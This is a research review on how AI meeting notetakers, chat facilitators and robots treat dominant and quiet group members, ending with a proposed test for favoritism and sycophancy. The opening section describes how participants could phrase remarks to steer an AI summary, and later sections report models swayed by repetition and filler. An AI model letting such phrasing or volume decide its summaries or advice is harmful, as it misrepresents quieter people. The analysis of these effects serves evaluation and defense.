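Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, predict that meeting participants will learn to phrase their remarks to influence the notetaker's summary as well as their colleagues. Someone might introduce a remark as the "key takeaway", since many notetakers produce a section with that heading. They might also keep the remark short, repeat it, contrast it with what doesn't matter, and make it early in the meeting or when the topic changes. Joel could say, "The key takeaway is the hotel's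 location, not the stairs."

This would create a new kind of dominant speaker, who gains influence over the record without talking more than anyone else. Evron and Schneier worry that it rewards the articulate over the wise. They argue from research on summarization and on attacks against language models, and don't measure whether the tricks work in meetings.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In the Parliament study, the Claude models represented early speakers better, but Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented the last speakers best. To benefit from timing, a participant would need to know which model the notetaker uses. Summarizing each speech separately would reduce the advantage of good timing, though perhaps not the advantage of using phrases that sound like headings.

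Evron and Schneier list several defenses, including giving less weight to repeated content and stock phrases, and showing readers where each part of a summary came from. They also mention weighting remarks by the speaker's role, which would make manipulation harder for junior staff but give senior people an advantage in the record even when their remarks were no better.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of a commercial notetaker that compares each person's share of the talking with their share of the summary. Vendors have much of the data such an audit would need. Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, already reports on talk time and finds that managers and other employees talk nearly the same amount, after adjusting for how many of each attend. It could run the same comparison on its summaries.

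## Experiments with chat facilitators and robots in live groups

An assistant in a group conversation can change who speaks while the group is still deciding. Researchers have tested this in live groups where a language model or robot acts as a facilitator, a teammate or an advocate for one member. Most of these studies measured how members spoke, which doesn't show how evenly the assistant treated them. For example, a facilitator could draw Marta and Ines into the workshop chat and still base its recommendation on Joel's hotel.

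### Drawing out what quiet members know

The clearest success at drawing people out comes from *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for an international sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which the group can find the best option only by pooling facts that different members hold. If each good fact about a city counts as 1 and each bad one as −1, the full set gave Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But every member's briefing favored Myloria, and some facts appeared in only one person's briefing, so the group learned them only if that person shared them.

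The researchers randomly assigned each group to have no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants and had the same core instructions as the model, to "make sure that everyone is heard from" and keep track of pros and cons. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

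Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending significantly more messages. At least some of the extra facts came from the least active members. GPT-4o raised the lowest individual contribution in a group by 0.41 new facts compared with no facilitator, while the highest did not change significantly. The rise probably came from people who would otherwise have added nothing, since the lowest contribution was similar in all four conditions among groups where everyone contributed at least one new fact.

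The model may have achieved this by addressing members directly, which it did in 68% of its messages, against 25% for human facilitators. It did so at least once in every group, with lines such as "Red, we haven't heard from you" (members had colors for names), whereas 23% of the human facilitators never called on anyone. But the model also wrote much longer messages and posted on a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't show that naming people made the difference.

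The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Among groups with no facilitator, 31% chose it, and the difference between 23% and 31% could be due to chance. An assistant might get Ines to mention the stairs without changing where the workshop takes place.

This experiment measured in detail what people contributed, but not whom GPT-4o called on. The researchers have released their data, so someone could check whether GPT-4o mostly called on the members who had contributed least.

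### Feeling included without speaking more equally

A facilitator can make people feel more included even when the balance of the conversation stays the same. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, each group of three had five minutes to talk, with $7,200 of real donations at stake overall. In the larger study, 225 groups each held three discussions in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarized, and one with a facilitator that monitored for problems such as low engagement or hasty agreement. Both facilitators used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

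| Facilitator | Human turns per discussion | Variance of turns | Inequality adjusted for volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 2.22 | 0.30 |
| Summarizing | 14.0 | 2.39 | 0.33 |
| Watching for problems | 14.0 | 2.14 | 0.31 |

The last column adjusts for how much people wrote, as in the earlier comparison of Haiku and Gemini, because they wrote slightly less when a facilitator was present. Neither facilitator made participation noticeably more equal, and the differences in variance are well within the margin of error.

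Participants still preferred having a facilitator. When explaining why, they mentioned inclusion about 200 times, with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard." People who preferred no facilitator didn't mention it. Parisi and colleagues call this perception an "illusion of inclusion", and their survey measures of equal participation showed no improvement either. But people can be heard better without speaking more, for example if the facilitator restates their point and others respond to it. Turn counts don't measure this, so participants' sense of inclusion may have been partly accurate.

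The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, the share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-watching facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. Transcripts suggest that such shifts happened because the facilitators repeated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made those numbers more prominent.

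This is the closest any facilitator experiment comes to showing favoritism. A facilitator that repeats the first split posted amplifies the first speaker. However, the published analysis compares charities, not the people who proposed the splits. It was also exploratory, so a new experiment should confirm the shifts before anyone relies on their size.

### A facilitator that nudges selectively

Córdova and colleagues designed a facilitator that steps in only when a group seems to need help. In their experiment, 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Everyone saw four of each candidate's ten ratings, and each member privately saw two more. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Groups had no facilitator, a shared one, or a private one for each member.

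When someone posted, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message that argued for another candidate. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the intervention with that score.

The scoring prompt instructs the model to raise the score for a nudge when one or two people dominate and someone hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines. The score should also rise if a member has spoken only in generalities. It should fall if everyone has recently said something substantive, the facilitator has nudged someone within about the last five messages, or the discussion has just started.

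A second prompt tells the shared facilitator to choose someone who hasn't contributed meaningfully recently and send them a friendly message of no more than 75 words, addressing them by name and inviting them to add information or respond to others. A private facilitator sends its nudge only to the member it assists. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones, but their own participants rated the shared facilitator more favorably on seven of eight questions. One person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member." An assistant that helps quiet members in private may therefore make others in the group wonder what it is telling those members.

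The procedure could also help a dominant speaker, because if anyone posts while GPT-5 is scoring or writing, the system discards the intervention and starts again with the updated chat. Someone who posts constantly could delay a nudge meant to make room for others. The experiment didn't test this, but the typical gap between messages was only 14 seconds, so the model had little time to finish.

Facilitation did not change how evenly people wrote. The Gini coefficient for words averaged about 0.19, which Córdova and colleagues describe as relatively equal participation. But a group of three has a Gini of about 0.19 when its members write 48%, 32% and 20% of the words, so the most talkative person can write more than twice as much as the quietest.

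After adjustment for the number of messages, groups with a shared facilitator posted 59% more messages agreeing on a candidate than groups without a facilitator, and groups with private facilitators posted 57% more. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. All three members voted for the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with either kind of facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one.

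Part of this improvement may come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with facilitators were much more likely to vote unanimously. Encouraging agreement is useful when the group is right, but it could also help Joel if Marta and Ines were tired of arguing. The message counts don't show whose preferred candidate people agreed with.

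This experiment, too, mainly measured how people spoke and voted. It recorded how many participants saw each kind of intervention, but not whether the summaries gave each member's points equal space.

### Why the three results differ

The city-choice experiment counted new facts, the charity experiment counted turns, and the hiring experiment measured how unequal people's word counts were, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Ines, for example, could add an important fact without writing more if she left out a remark about lunch. Together, the experiments suggest that facilitators change what people say more readily than how much they say.

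The facilitators also differed in how much they tried to draw people out. GPT-4o called on someone in most of its messages. In the charity experiment, the problem-watching facilitator intervened most often because people agreed without giving reasons or ignored one another's reasoning, not because someone was silent. In the hiring experiment, about four in ten groups with a shared facilitator received no nudges. Group size may also matter, since staying silent is easier in a group of five than in one of three. In the charity task, nobody held facts that the others lacked, so a facilitator had less to gain by questioning a quiet member.

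Several differences may explain why facilitation improved decisions about candidates but not about cities. The hiring task had a clear rule for identifying the best candidate, and one of the three members started with information that favored that candidate. In the city task, everyone's information favored the wrong city. The hiring facilitator also challenged early agreement and used a newer model.

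It had another advantage that a workplace assistant would seldom have. Its instructions listed which kinds of rating each member held, though not the ratings themselves, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. The assistant in the workshop chat would have no instructions identifying Ines as the person to ask about stairs. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

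Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model develop its own rules for facilitation from real group conversations and the participants' feedback. They then tested the rules in 462 conversations with 154 new groups of three. The tasks were an open discussion, a negotiation over money and a choice of charity. The new facilitator took about 25% fewer turns and wrote 29% fewer words than facilitators that followed expert-written prompts. It also did better on some measures, with participants reporting that they felt safer and better heard.

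Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings of their experience, which Liu and colleagues suggest could reflect a more equitable conversation. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured how people felt, not how the facilitator treated each person. Ratings on a five-point scale also tend to cluster near the top, so the better averages may partly explain the narrower spread. The two kinds of facilitator worked with different groups in separate stages of the research, so other differences between the stages could also have affected the results.

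### When the assistant talks most

The assistant is sometimes the dominant speaker. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. The teams had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and played a teammate called Clever Lamarr.

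The agent was the most talkative member of each of the 16 teams. Its messages contained less new information than the students' did, but teammates took them up about as much. Students in these teams picked up less on what teammates had said than students in all-human teams did, with average scores of 0.065 and 0.098. Others also picked up on their messages about a third less, and they were less likely to feel that the team shared voice and influence equally.

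The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. With 16 teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.81. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, notes that the researchers observed the AI's dominance but never varied it. The AI may have dominated because students wrote less in teams that were already going badly. Graffius is a consultant who promotes his own framework for teamwork, but the objection is sound.

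Teams with the AI had two people and the others had three, so some of the differences between them may come from having one fewer person to respond to. A third condition, with two students and no AI, would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer people.

The result also comes from one small model with a fixed persona. Graffius reports that the researchers limited its messages to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, so it probably dominated by posting often rather than at length. The pattern isn't limited to the smaller model, though. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same research group in which a GPT-4 teammate also took a dominant role and was wordy and repetitive.

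Facilitators can also dominate a chat. In the smaller of the two charity studies, which compared models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote only 226, but participants liked it less than Gemini. People may tolerate a wordy facilitator more than a wordy teammate, since they expect a facilitator to summarize. An evaluator who leaves the assistant out of the balance scores should therefore report its share of the conversation separately.

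The UC Irvine study measured how people spoke to one another and how they felt about it. It also measured the AI's overall responsiveness to its teammates, which was similar to the students' own. That average doesn't show whether the AI responded equally to both students. Each team had only two students, so the researchers could calculate a separate score for each and check whether the more talkative one got more of the AI's attention.

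### Speaking up for a junior colleague

An assistant can also support a group's weakest member on purpose. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups of four. Three members of each group played senior employees and one played a junior. Their instructions encouraged the seniors to choose a safe option and the junior to choose a bold one. The researchers told the juniors that part of their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, but paid everyone the same amount.

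Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o challenged the majority view after every eight messages with counterarguments of its own. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as if they were its own. The seniors didn't know this was possible, so they couldn't tell which arguments came from the junior.

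The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety is the sense that speaking up won't lead to punishment or embarrassment.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

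Relaying the junior's views therefore harmed the person it was meant to protect, and interviews suggest why. Juniors expected their arguments to get a better hearing if the AI presented them, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. One junior felt that the AI had made their idea sound too formal.

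When the AI offered its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalized. One junior said the AI's dissent meant they weren't the only one who stood out. But neither version increased the juniors' influence much. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI offering counterarguments raised both juniors' and seniors' satisfaction and did not significantly change their psychological safety. Its 12 groups are probably the same ones as in the 2026 paper, because both papers give the same mean and standard deviation for juniors' safety with the AI. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that counterarguments help.

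If they are the same groups, the harm from relaying was larger than it appears in the table. Juniors in those 12 groups rated their safety at 3.67 without AI, so for all 24 juniors to average 4.25, the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83. Those 12 juniors' rating fell to 3.17 when the AI relayed their views, a drop of about 1.7 points instead of 1.1. Each version of the AI had only 12 juniors, so the size of these effects is uncertain, though the fall in rated safety was statistically clear.

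In this experiment, the researchers decided how the assistant would treat people by giving the junior a private channel that no senior had. They measured how much people wrote and how they felt. Juniors with the private channel typed an average of 709 characters, compared with 578 for juniors without AI, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The finding also complicates the idea of giving extra help to quiet people. If the workshop assistant raised the stairs as its own concern, Joel might dismiss it as a computer's quibble in front of Ines. Crediting her would show that the concern came from a person, but it would also expose her to any backlash. The experiment didn't test crediting the person. For now, it is probably safer to ask people like Ines whether they want the assistant to speak for them and whether it should use their name.

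### How a robot chooses whom to address

When a robot asks a group a question, it usually has to direct the question to someone. Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Moderating Group Conversation Dynamics with Social Robots*, tested five policies for choosing that person. They divided 300 middle-school students in Genoa into 75 groups of four, with 15 groups for each policy. Each group talked for 15 minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot.

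Two of the policies tried to balance participation. Pepper identified speakers by voice and kept a record of the most recent turns. For each student *i*, it calculated a dominance score,

*D<sub>i</sub>* = 0.5*T<sub>i</sub>* + 0.5*W<sub>i</sub>*,

where *T<sub>i</sub>* is the student's share of recent speaking time and *W<sub>i</sub>* is their share of recent words. Pepper then addressed the student with the lowest score. Suppose Anna has 50% of the recent speaking time and 60% of the words, so her score is 0.55. If Dev has 10% of the time and 5% of the words, his score is 0.075, and if nobody scores lower, Pepper turns to Dev.

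When someone else answered a question meant for Dev, Pepper ignored the answer and repeated the question to Dev under the strict balancing policy. Under the flexible policy, it replied to whoever had spoken before asking Dev again.

Two other policies were meant to keep the group from splitting up. Pepper tracked how often each student spoke right after each of the others, and an algorithm used these patterns to divide the group into subgroups. At each turn, the robot addressed a random student from a different subgroup. Again, one policy was strict and the other flexible. Under the fifth, neutral policy, Pepper did not try to influence who spoke.

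The table shows the average gap between the most and least active students and the average number of subgroups. A student who talks with nobody else in particular counts as a subgroup of one.

| Policy | Gap in speaking time | Gap in words | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 seconds | 66 | 3.0 |
| Balancing, strict | 8 seconds | 14 | 1.9 |
| Balancing, flexible | 7 seconds | 13 | 2.0 |
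| Subgroups, strict | 19 seconds | 32 | 2.0 |
| Subgroups, flexible | 20 seconds | 33 | 2.1 |

Both balancing policies cut the gap in speaking time by at least 80%. The flexible version worked about as well as the strict one, so a robot doesn't need to ignore talkative people to hear from quiet ones. The balancing policies also reduced the number of subgroups as much as the policies designed for that purpose.

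These effects are much larger than those of the chat facilitators, probably because Pepper had more control over the conversation. It could ask one student a question and, if someone else answered, ask again. A chat facilitator posts only occasionally, and people can scroll past its messages. But Pepper's success may not carry over to talk among the students themselves. Students' answers to Pepper count toward their speaking time, so the robot could even out the totals by getting an answer from each of them. The researchers also judged the balancing policies on almost the same quantity the policies were designed to improve.

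A rule based on speaking time also treats a shy student the same as one who has nothing to add, and it ignores what people say. But it can make some recognition errors less harmful. If Pepper misses one of Dev's remarks, Dev's score falls and the robot turns to him sooner. A meeting summary doesn't correct for a missed remark in this way.

Grassi and colleagues measured how the students spoke. The policies specify how Pepper should distribute its attention, but the published results don't report how often it addressed each student. That count would be easy to check against the rule, because anyone with the speaking times and word counts could recalculate the scores.

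That check is harder when a language model decides whom to address, as in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction*. The model's explanations were mostly about fairness, but they don't show whether it addressed people fairly. A model could cite fairness every time it spoke and still keep addressing the same person. An evaluator would need to record whom it addressed and compare that with how much each person had said beforehand.

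## Meeting assistants in video calls and workplaces

Unlike most of the groups in those experiments, people in workplace meetings already have ranks and relationships, and somebody has usually set up the assistant before anyone speaks. Researchers have tried assistants that restrain talkative people on video calls, and a few have studied assistants in real teams.

### Private warnings to talkative people

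In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people who used video calls in group work to design a "virtual co-host" that would make meetings more inclusive. The participants wanted it to ask before it stepped in and to give criticism privately. The researchers then built a simple version that followed fixed rules.

The co-host recorded how long each person spoke. After eight minutes, it checked whether anyone except the host had spoken more than twice the average or less than half of it. If so, or once half the meeting had passed, it privately asked everyone with below-average speaking time whether they had felt able to express themselves and whether other members had inhibited them. If someone reported a problem, it sent the host advice and a chart of speaking times. If other members were the cause, it also messaged the most talkative of them.

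The test involved 68 people in 12 groups, who ranked items by their usefulness on a lifeboat. The co-host joined seven of the groups. It sent warnings in only two of the first five, once because a participant had typed the wrong answer, so the researchers triggered warnings by hand in the last two. People in the seven groups reported fewer problems with communication and status, but the warnings can't explain this, because the better ratings remained when the researchers left out the groups that had received them. The researchers suspect a placebo effect, in which people rate a meeting more highly because an AI is present.

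People who did get warnings tended to explain them away. One talkative participant felt they were "being fair to people", while a quieter member of the same meeting was frustrated by how little time there was for discussion. The conclusion that behavior didn't change is based mainly on interviews, so a small effect on speaking times remains possible.

Houtti and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which a display visible to the whole group led talkative people to speak less. They suggest that people care more about being judged by their colleagues than by a program. If so, criticizing Joel privately spares him embarrassment but also makes the criticism easier to ignore.

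### Feedback that colleagues send through an agent

*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent, Emily, which was meant to add that social pressure through feedback from colleagues. Emily ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After a meeting, it chatted privately with each person about how the meeting had gone and anonymously passed on whatever feedback they approved.

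Before the next meeting, Emily used induced hypocrisy, in which someone endorses a norm and then recalls a time they broke it. The discomfort is supposed to make them follow the norm. If Joel's colleagues had complained that he talked over them, Emily might have helped him set a goal of letting others finish and then asked when he had last interrupted someone. The goal stayed on the person's screen during the meeting.

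In the lab, seven groups of people who already knew one another, 28 in total, each held two meetings of up to 25 minutes. They had the goal-setting conversation only before the second meeting. Their median rating of how much Emily influenced their participation rose from 0.13 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rated the second meeting better on four of five measures of quality.

Speaking times also became more balanced, but the change could be due to chance. The Gini coefficient fell by an amount that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). A second analysis gave each person a score of

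|ln(speaking share / equal share)|,

which is 0 for someone who speaks exactly as much as an equal split would give them. The average score fell by 0.146 (*p* = 0.15). For a person with 50% of the talk in a group of four, a drop of that size would mean speaking about 43% of the time. That would be a modest improvement if it were real.

Every group had its ordinary meeting first, so practice or growing comfort with the software might explain some of the change. The researchers alternated which of two tasks came first, which controls for a difference in difficulty between the tasks but not for practice. A comparison with groups that held two ordinary meetings would help show how much of the change came from practice or comfort with the software.

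### Emily at a consulting firm

The researchers then studied Emily at a firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. After testing the software for a week, ten people held one ordinary meeting and, a week later, one with the goal-setting conversation. They rated Emily's influence slightly higher in the second meeting (0.63 against 0.50, *p* = 0.06), but meeting quality did not measurably improve.

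People mostly didn't use Emily to exchange feedback. Only four of the ten gave any, and three of those offered only praise, whereas 20 of the 28 people in the lab had given feedback. Interviews with nine of the ten pointed to several organizational barriers:

- Employees rushed through the conversations to get to their next meeting.
- Questions about inclusion seemed out of place in a short check-in about the day's work.
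- Junior staff liked avoiding confrontation, but senior staff thought people should learn to criticize one another directly.
- Written feedback left no room to ask what a colleague meant or to see how they took it.

Some people used Emily to reflect on their own behavior instead. One realized they had been expecting too much of a less experienced consultant and set a goal of going back to basics. No colleague had to complain to prompt this, because Emily always added its own suggestion about making sure everyone could participate.

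Most of the meetings in the field study had only two people, typically a supervisor and someone working under them, so the study is a poor test of how Emily affects a dominant speaker in a larger group. Anonymity also offers little protection in a meeting of two, since the supervisor would know who had complained. An assistant that waits for complaints may be less helpful in meetings where people are afraid to complain.

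Houtti's (2025) dissertation, *Designing AI agents to improve virtual meeting inclusion*, also reports a field deployment of an agent that uses induced hypocrisy. This appears to be the same deployment, so it doesn't count as evidence from a second workplace.

### Influence through settings and access

Someone can influence an assistant without saying much in the meeting. Interviews for Houtti's dissertation found that video platforms encourage meeting leaders to control social and technical settings, which gives them "outsize influence" over who faces barriers to participation. An assistant adds settings to control. If Marta had installed the workshop assistant, chosen the documents it read and told it to put the budget first, she could have steered its advice even with a speaking share of zero.

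The virtual co-host's chart showed the host everyone's speaking time except the host's own, because the researchers didn't want to discourage hosts from leading. In one meeting, the chart therefore left out the largest share of speaking time, the host's 68.7%. That meeting ended after about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. Participants were generally comfortable with the host seeing everyone else's times, but one warned that a boss who disliked someone could use the figures against them.

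Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026), in *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*, interviewed 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women, about male-dominated teams. Some wanted an assistant to tell the team lead privately when women weren't getting a chance to speak. This could work well unless the lead is talking over them. One participant wanted AI to credit "contribution, not volume" and worried that existing tools learn from the loudest people. These interviews record hopes and fears, so they don't establish that the tools favor dominant speakers.

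Commercial assistants also give some users more control than others. According to Microsoft, licensed users can give instructions to Facilitator, an agent for Teams meetings, by mentioning it in the chat. They can ask it to add topics to the agenda, for example, so whose topics it adds could depend more on who has a license than on how much each person speaks. Microsoft's *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026) describes a feature that posts answers without being asked. The feature depends on a web search setting that administrators control, though users can remove Facilitator from a meeting.

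According to an older Microsoft help page, participants can also add to or edit the shared AI notes. Ines could put the stairs back in, but Joel could also rewrite her point. Evron and Schneier point out that people treat an AI summary as impartial evidence, so the last person to edit it may have considerable influence.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, gives the most detailed account of these problems in working teams. It studies an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months, and draws on interviews with 17 people from 11 of the teams. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but a separate group of researchers ran and analyzed the interviews.

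An administrator in each team chose the folders, documents and bug reports that the agent could read by default, and other members could share more with it. The agent treated every file as equally current and authoritative, so it sometimes repeated old or speculative notes as fact. This could favor people whose documents are in the default folders, even if they say nothing in the chat.

It was less clear who could give orders to the agent. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling them what to do. When an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team channel, it sent the lead a direct message asking for such feedback in private. So it didn't simply defer to rank, at least in its tone.

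The agent also asked two people who were monopolizing the conversation in a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread, and a participant approved. But it interrupted healthy debates, offering to schedule meetings that nobody wanted. An agent that reacts to the number of messages can mistake a useful argument for a problem.

Leaders can also influence an agent through private channels. One participant wanted an agent that knew what leaders had discussed in their own chat and used discretion about what to share with the team. Such an agent could favor the leaders' preferred plan without the team knowing why. To detect this, an evaluator would need to know what the agent had read elsewhere as well as who spoke in the team's chat.

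### When a personal assistant involves other people

Many workplace assistants began as tools for one person. The review by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers what goes wrong when other people use such an assistant, or when it merely records them or reads their messages.

The review searched five databases for research from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. Removing duplicates, screening the rest and following citations produced a final set of 58 studies. To be included, a study had to trace a risk to the involvement of someone besides the main user. The studies contained 118 such cases, 94 supported by the study's own evidence and 24 by argument alone.

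| Risk | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches the wrong person | 52 | A voice assistant reveals one user's secret to another |
| Confusion over authority and resources | 21 | An assistant follows the person with less authority |
| Errors in attribution and turn-taking | 20 | An assistant credits one person's statement to another |
| Poor coordination of a group task | 17 | A travel plan leaves out one person's preferences |
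| Social disruption | 8 | People censor themselves because others can read their chats |

These counts show what researchers have reported, not how often the problems occur. Eight cases came from one study, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. Favoritism toward talkative people isn't one of the categories, though errors in several of them could produce it. For instance, if an assistant credited Ines's objection to Joel, it could treat the objection as a detail of his plan.

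Researchers had implemented a response to only 32 of the 118 cases. For attribution, some systems recognize speakers and keep a separate profile for each. But Chen and colleagues found no tests of whether these systems can handle expressions that mean different things to different members, or whether tracking speakers' roles prevents errors about what each person currently wants. They also found no test of speaker verification for a case where two users' voices were so alike that one could get the other's private information.

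Chen and colleagues suggest keeping each statement linked to its speaker in memory, summaries and searches, and noting when it is unclear who spoke. This would mean storing more information about who said what, so they recommend measuring this increase alongside any fall in errors.

### What vendors measure

Read AI's *Power Dynamics in Meetings* covers 159,870 meetings over 60 days, far more than the academic studies. Managers spoke about 3% more than other employees, which is the small gap mentioned earlier. With the same adjustment for numbers, women spoke about 9% more than men, and people in a conference room spoke more than five times as much as remote participants.

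Read AI presents the first two results as a sign that AI makes participation in meetings more equal, since earlier research found that men and senior people talk more. But it studied only meetings that used its software, and it did not assign the software at random. The company acknowledges that organizations with more balanced meetings may be more likely to adopt such tools. It also guessed gender from first names and took rank from self-reported job titles.

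Group averages can hide dominance in individual meetings. If a manager speaks for 80% of one two-person meeting and an employee speaks for 80% of the next, managers and employees have equal averages even though one person dominated each meeting.

The conference-room gap has at least two possible explanations. Read AI suggests that people in a room forget about the software and return to old habits. The gap may also come from a counting error. If five people share a microphone and the software counts them as one participant, that participant will seem to speak five times as much as each remote colleague, even when everyone speaks equally.

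Read AI also ranks industries with a "Dominance Index" that combines speaking time with engagement, language, muting and punctuality, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone talked a lot. Neither the index nor the speaking times measure whose requests the assistant answered or whose points it put in the summary.

According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about agents in Microsoft Teams*, the company evaluated Facilitator using manual and automatic tests on internal data, further tests with offensive and malicious chat messages, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. None of these methods, as described, compares how Facilitator treats talkative and quiet people. User ratings could make uneven treatment harder to detect, because someone whose question gets no answer has no reply to rate.

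## How to design a test for favoritism

An evaluator can look for favoritism with a swap test by switching which speaker is dominant, keeping the content the same, and comparing the assistant's outputs. The full test described here is a proposal. Researchers have already used most of its parts, but only with single users or on models that judge texts. *Beyond Sycophancy* points out that existing sycophancy tests assume one user pushing in one direction. A group test needs at least two people pushing in different directions.

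### Writing the disputes

Each dispute needs two positions whose merits are equal or known. Suppose Marta, Joel and Ines are planning a workshop, and Joel and Ines disagree about its hours. Running it from 9 to 4 would avoid the evening rush and leave an hour for other work at the end of the day, while running it from 10 to 5 would avoid the morning rush and leave that hour at the start. Joel and Ines have equal authority and give two reasons each. Marta, who has no preference, always writes last and asks the assistant which hours to choose, so neither Joel nor Ines gains from being the person who asks.

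Both sides must supply the same amount of information. Pan, Fan and colleagues note in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2025) that studies of sycophancy put most of the information in the user's messages, while studies that find models stubborn put most of it in the model's own. In their test, the user and the assistant gave equal numbers of conflicting facts, such as different colors for the same object, and each spoke last half the time.

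A model may favor one side of a dispute that its writer considers balanced, so the evaluator should first run a neutral version many times, with Joel and Ines each stating their case once in the same style. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly collected 21 answers from each model to each of 240 moral questions. They then added a user who was "fairly confident" of the opposite view. This changed a model's answer about 40 percentage points more often on questions where its original answers had been split than on those where all 21 had agreed.

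Balanced disputes are the most sensitive test, but they exaggerate how much favoritism a group would see day to day. Most of the 240 questions got the same answer every time. An evaluator should include some lopsided disputes and report their results separately.

To know which speaker is right, the evaluator can use disputes with a checkable answer, such as whether a train connection arrives by nine or how to solve the Wason logic puzzle. The question has to be hard enough that the assistant is unsure of the answer. Huang and Zhang left two models out of their arithmetic test because those models still answered correctly at the hardest usable level.

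Questions of conduct have no such answer key, but a test can use people's judgments instead. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the top comment on each of 4,000 Reddit posts as the standard for whether the writer was at fault. A top comment is one popular opinion, so it is a weaker standard than a timetable.

### Adding words without adding arguments

The hardest step is to make one person talk more without giving them a better case. There are several ways to do it, and each changes something else:

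| Method | What Joel does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Sends one message's text as four messages | Nothing in the wording, but he writes no more words |
| Repeating | Gives the same two reasons four times | He seems to care more |
| Rewording at length | Describes the evening traffic in detail | The reason may become clearer or more vivid |
| Unrelated talk | Also writes about the lunch menu | He may seem friendlier or less focused |

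Filler such as "I've thought about this a lot" can itself influence a model. Huang and Zhang inserted different texts into a model's earlier answer and measured how well the model then held its position against a user. Text that claimed careful thought but contained no argument worked almost as well as real reasons of the same length. They also tried filler without that claim, but for one model it was 2.3 times as long as the reasons, which confounded the comparison.

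The effect of repetition depends on the model. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four small models five simulated news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts each appeared once. The models then rated the repeated statement and three new ones. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements as more true. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every quality, including interest and importance, which suggests it was responding to familiarity. GPT-5-nano did not rate them as more true.

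The evaluator should run two versions of the conversation with the same word count. In one, the dominant speaker repeats earlier claims. In the other, the speaker talks about something unrelated, such as lunch. If only the repetition changes the assistant's recommendation, the assistant is responding to repeated claims. If the unrelated talk changes it too, the assistant is responding to how much the speaker talks.

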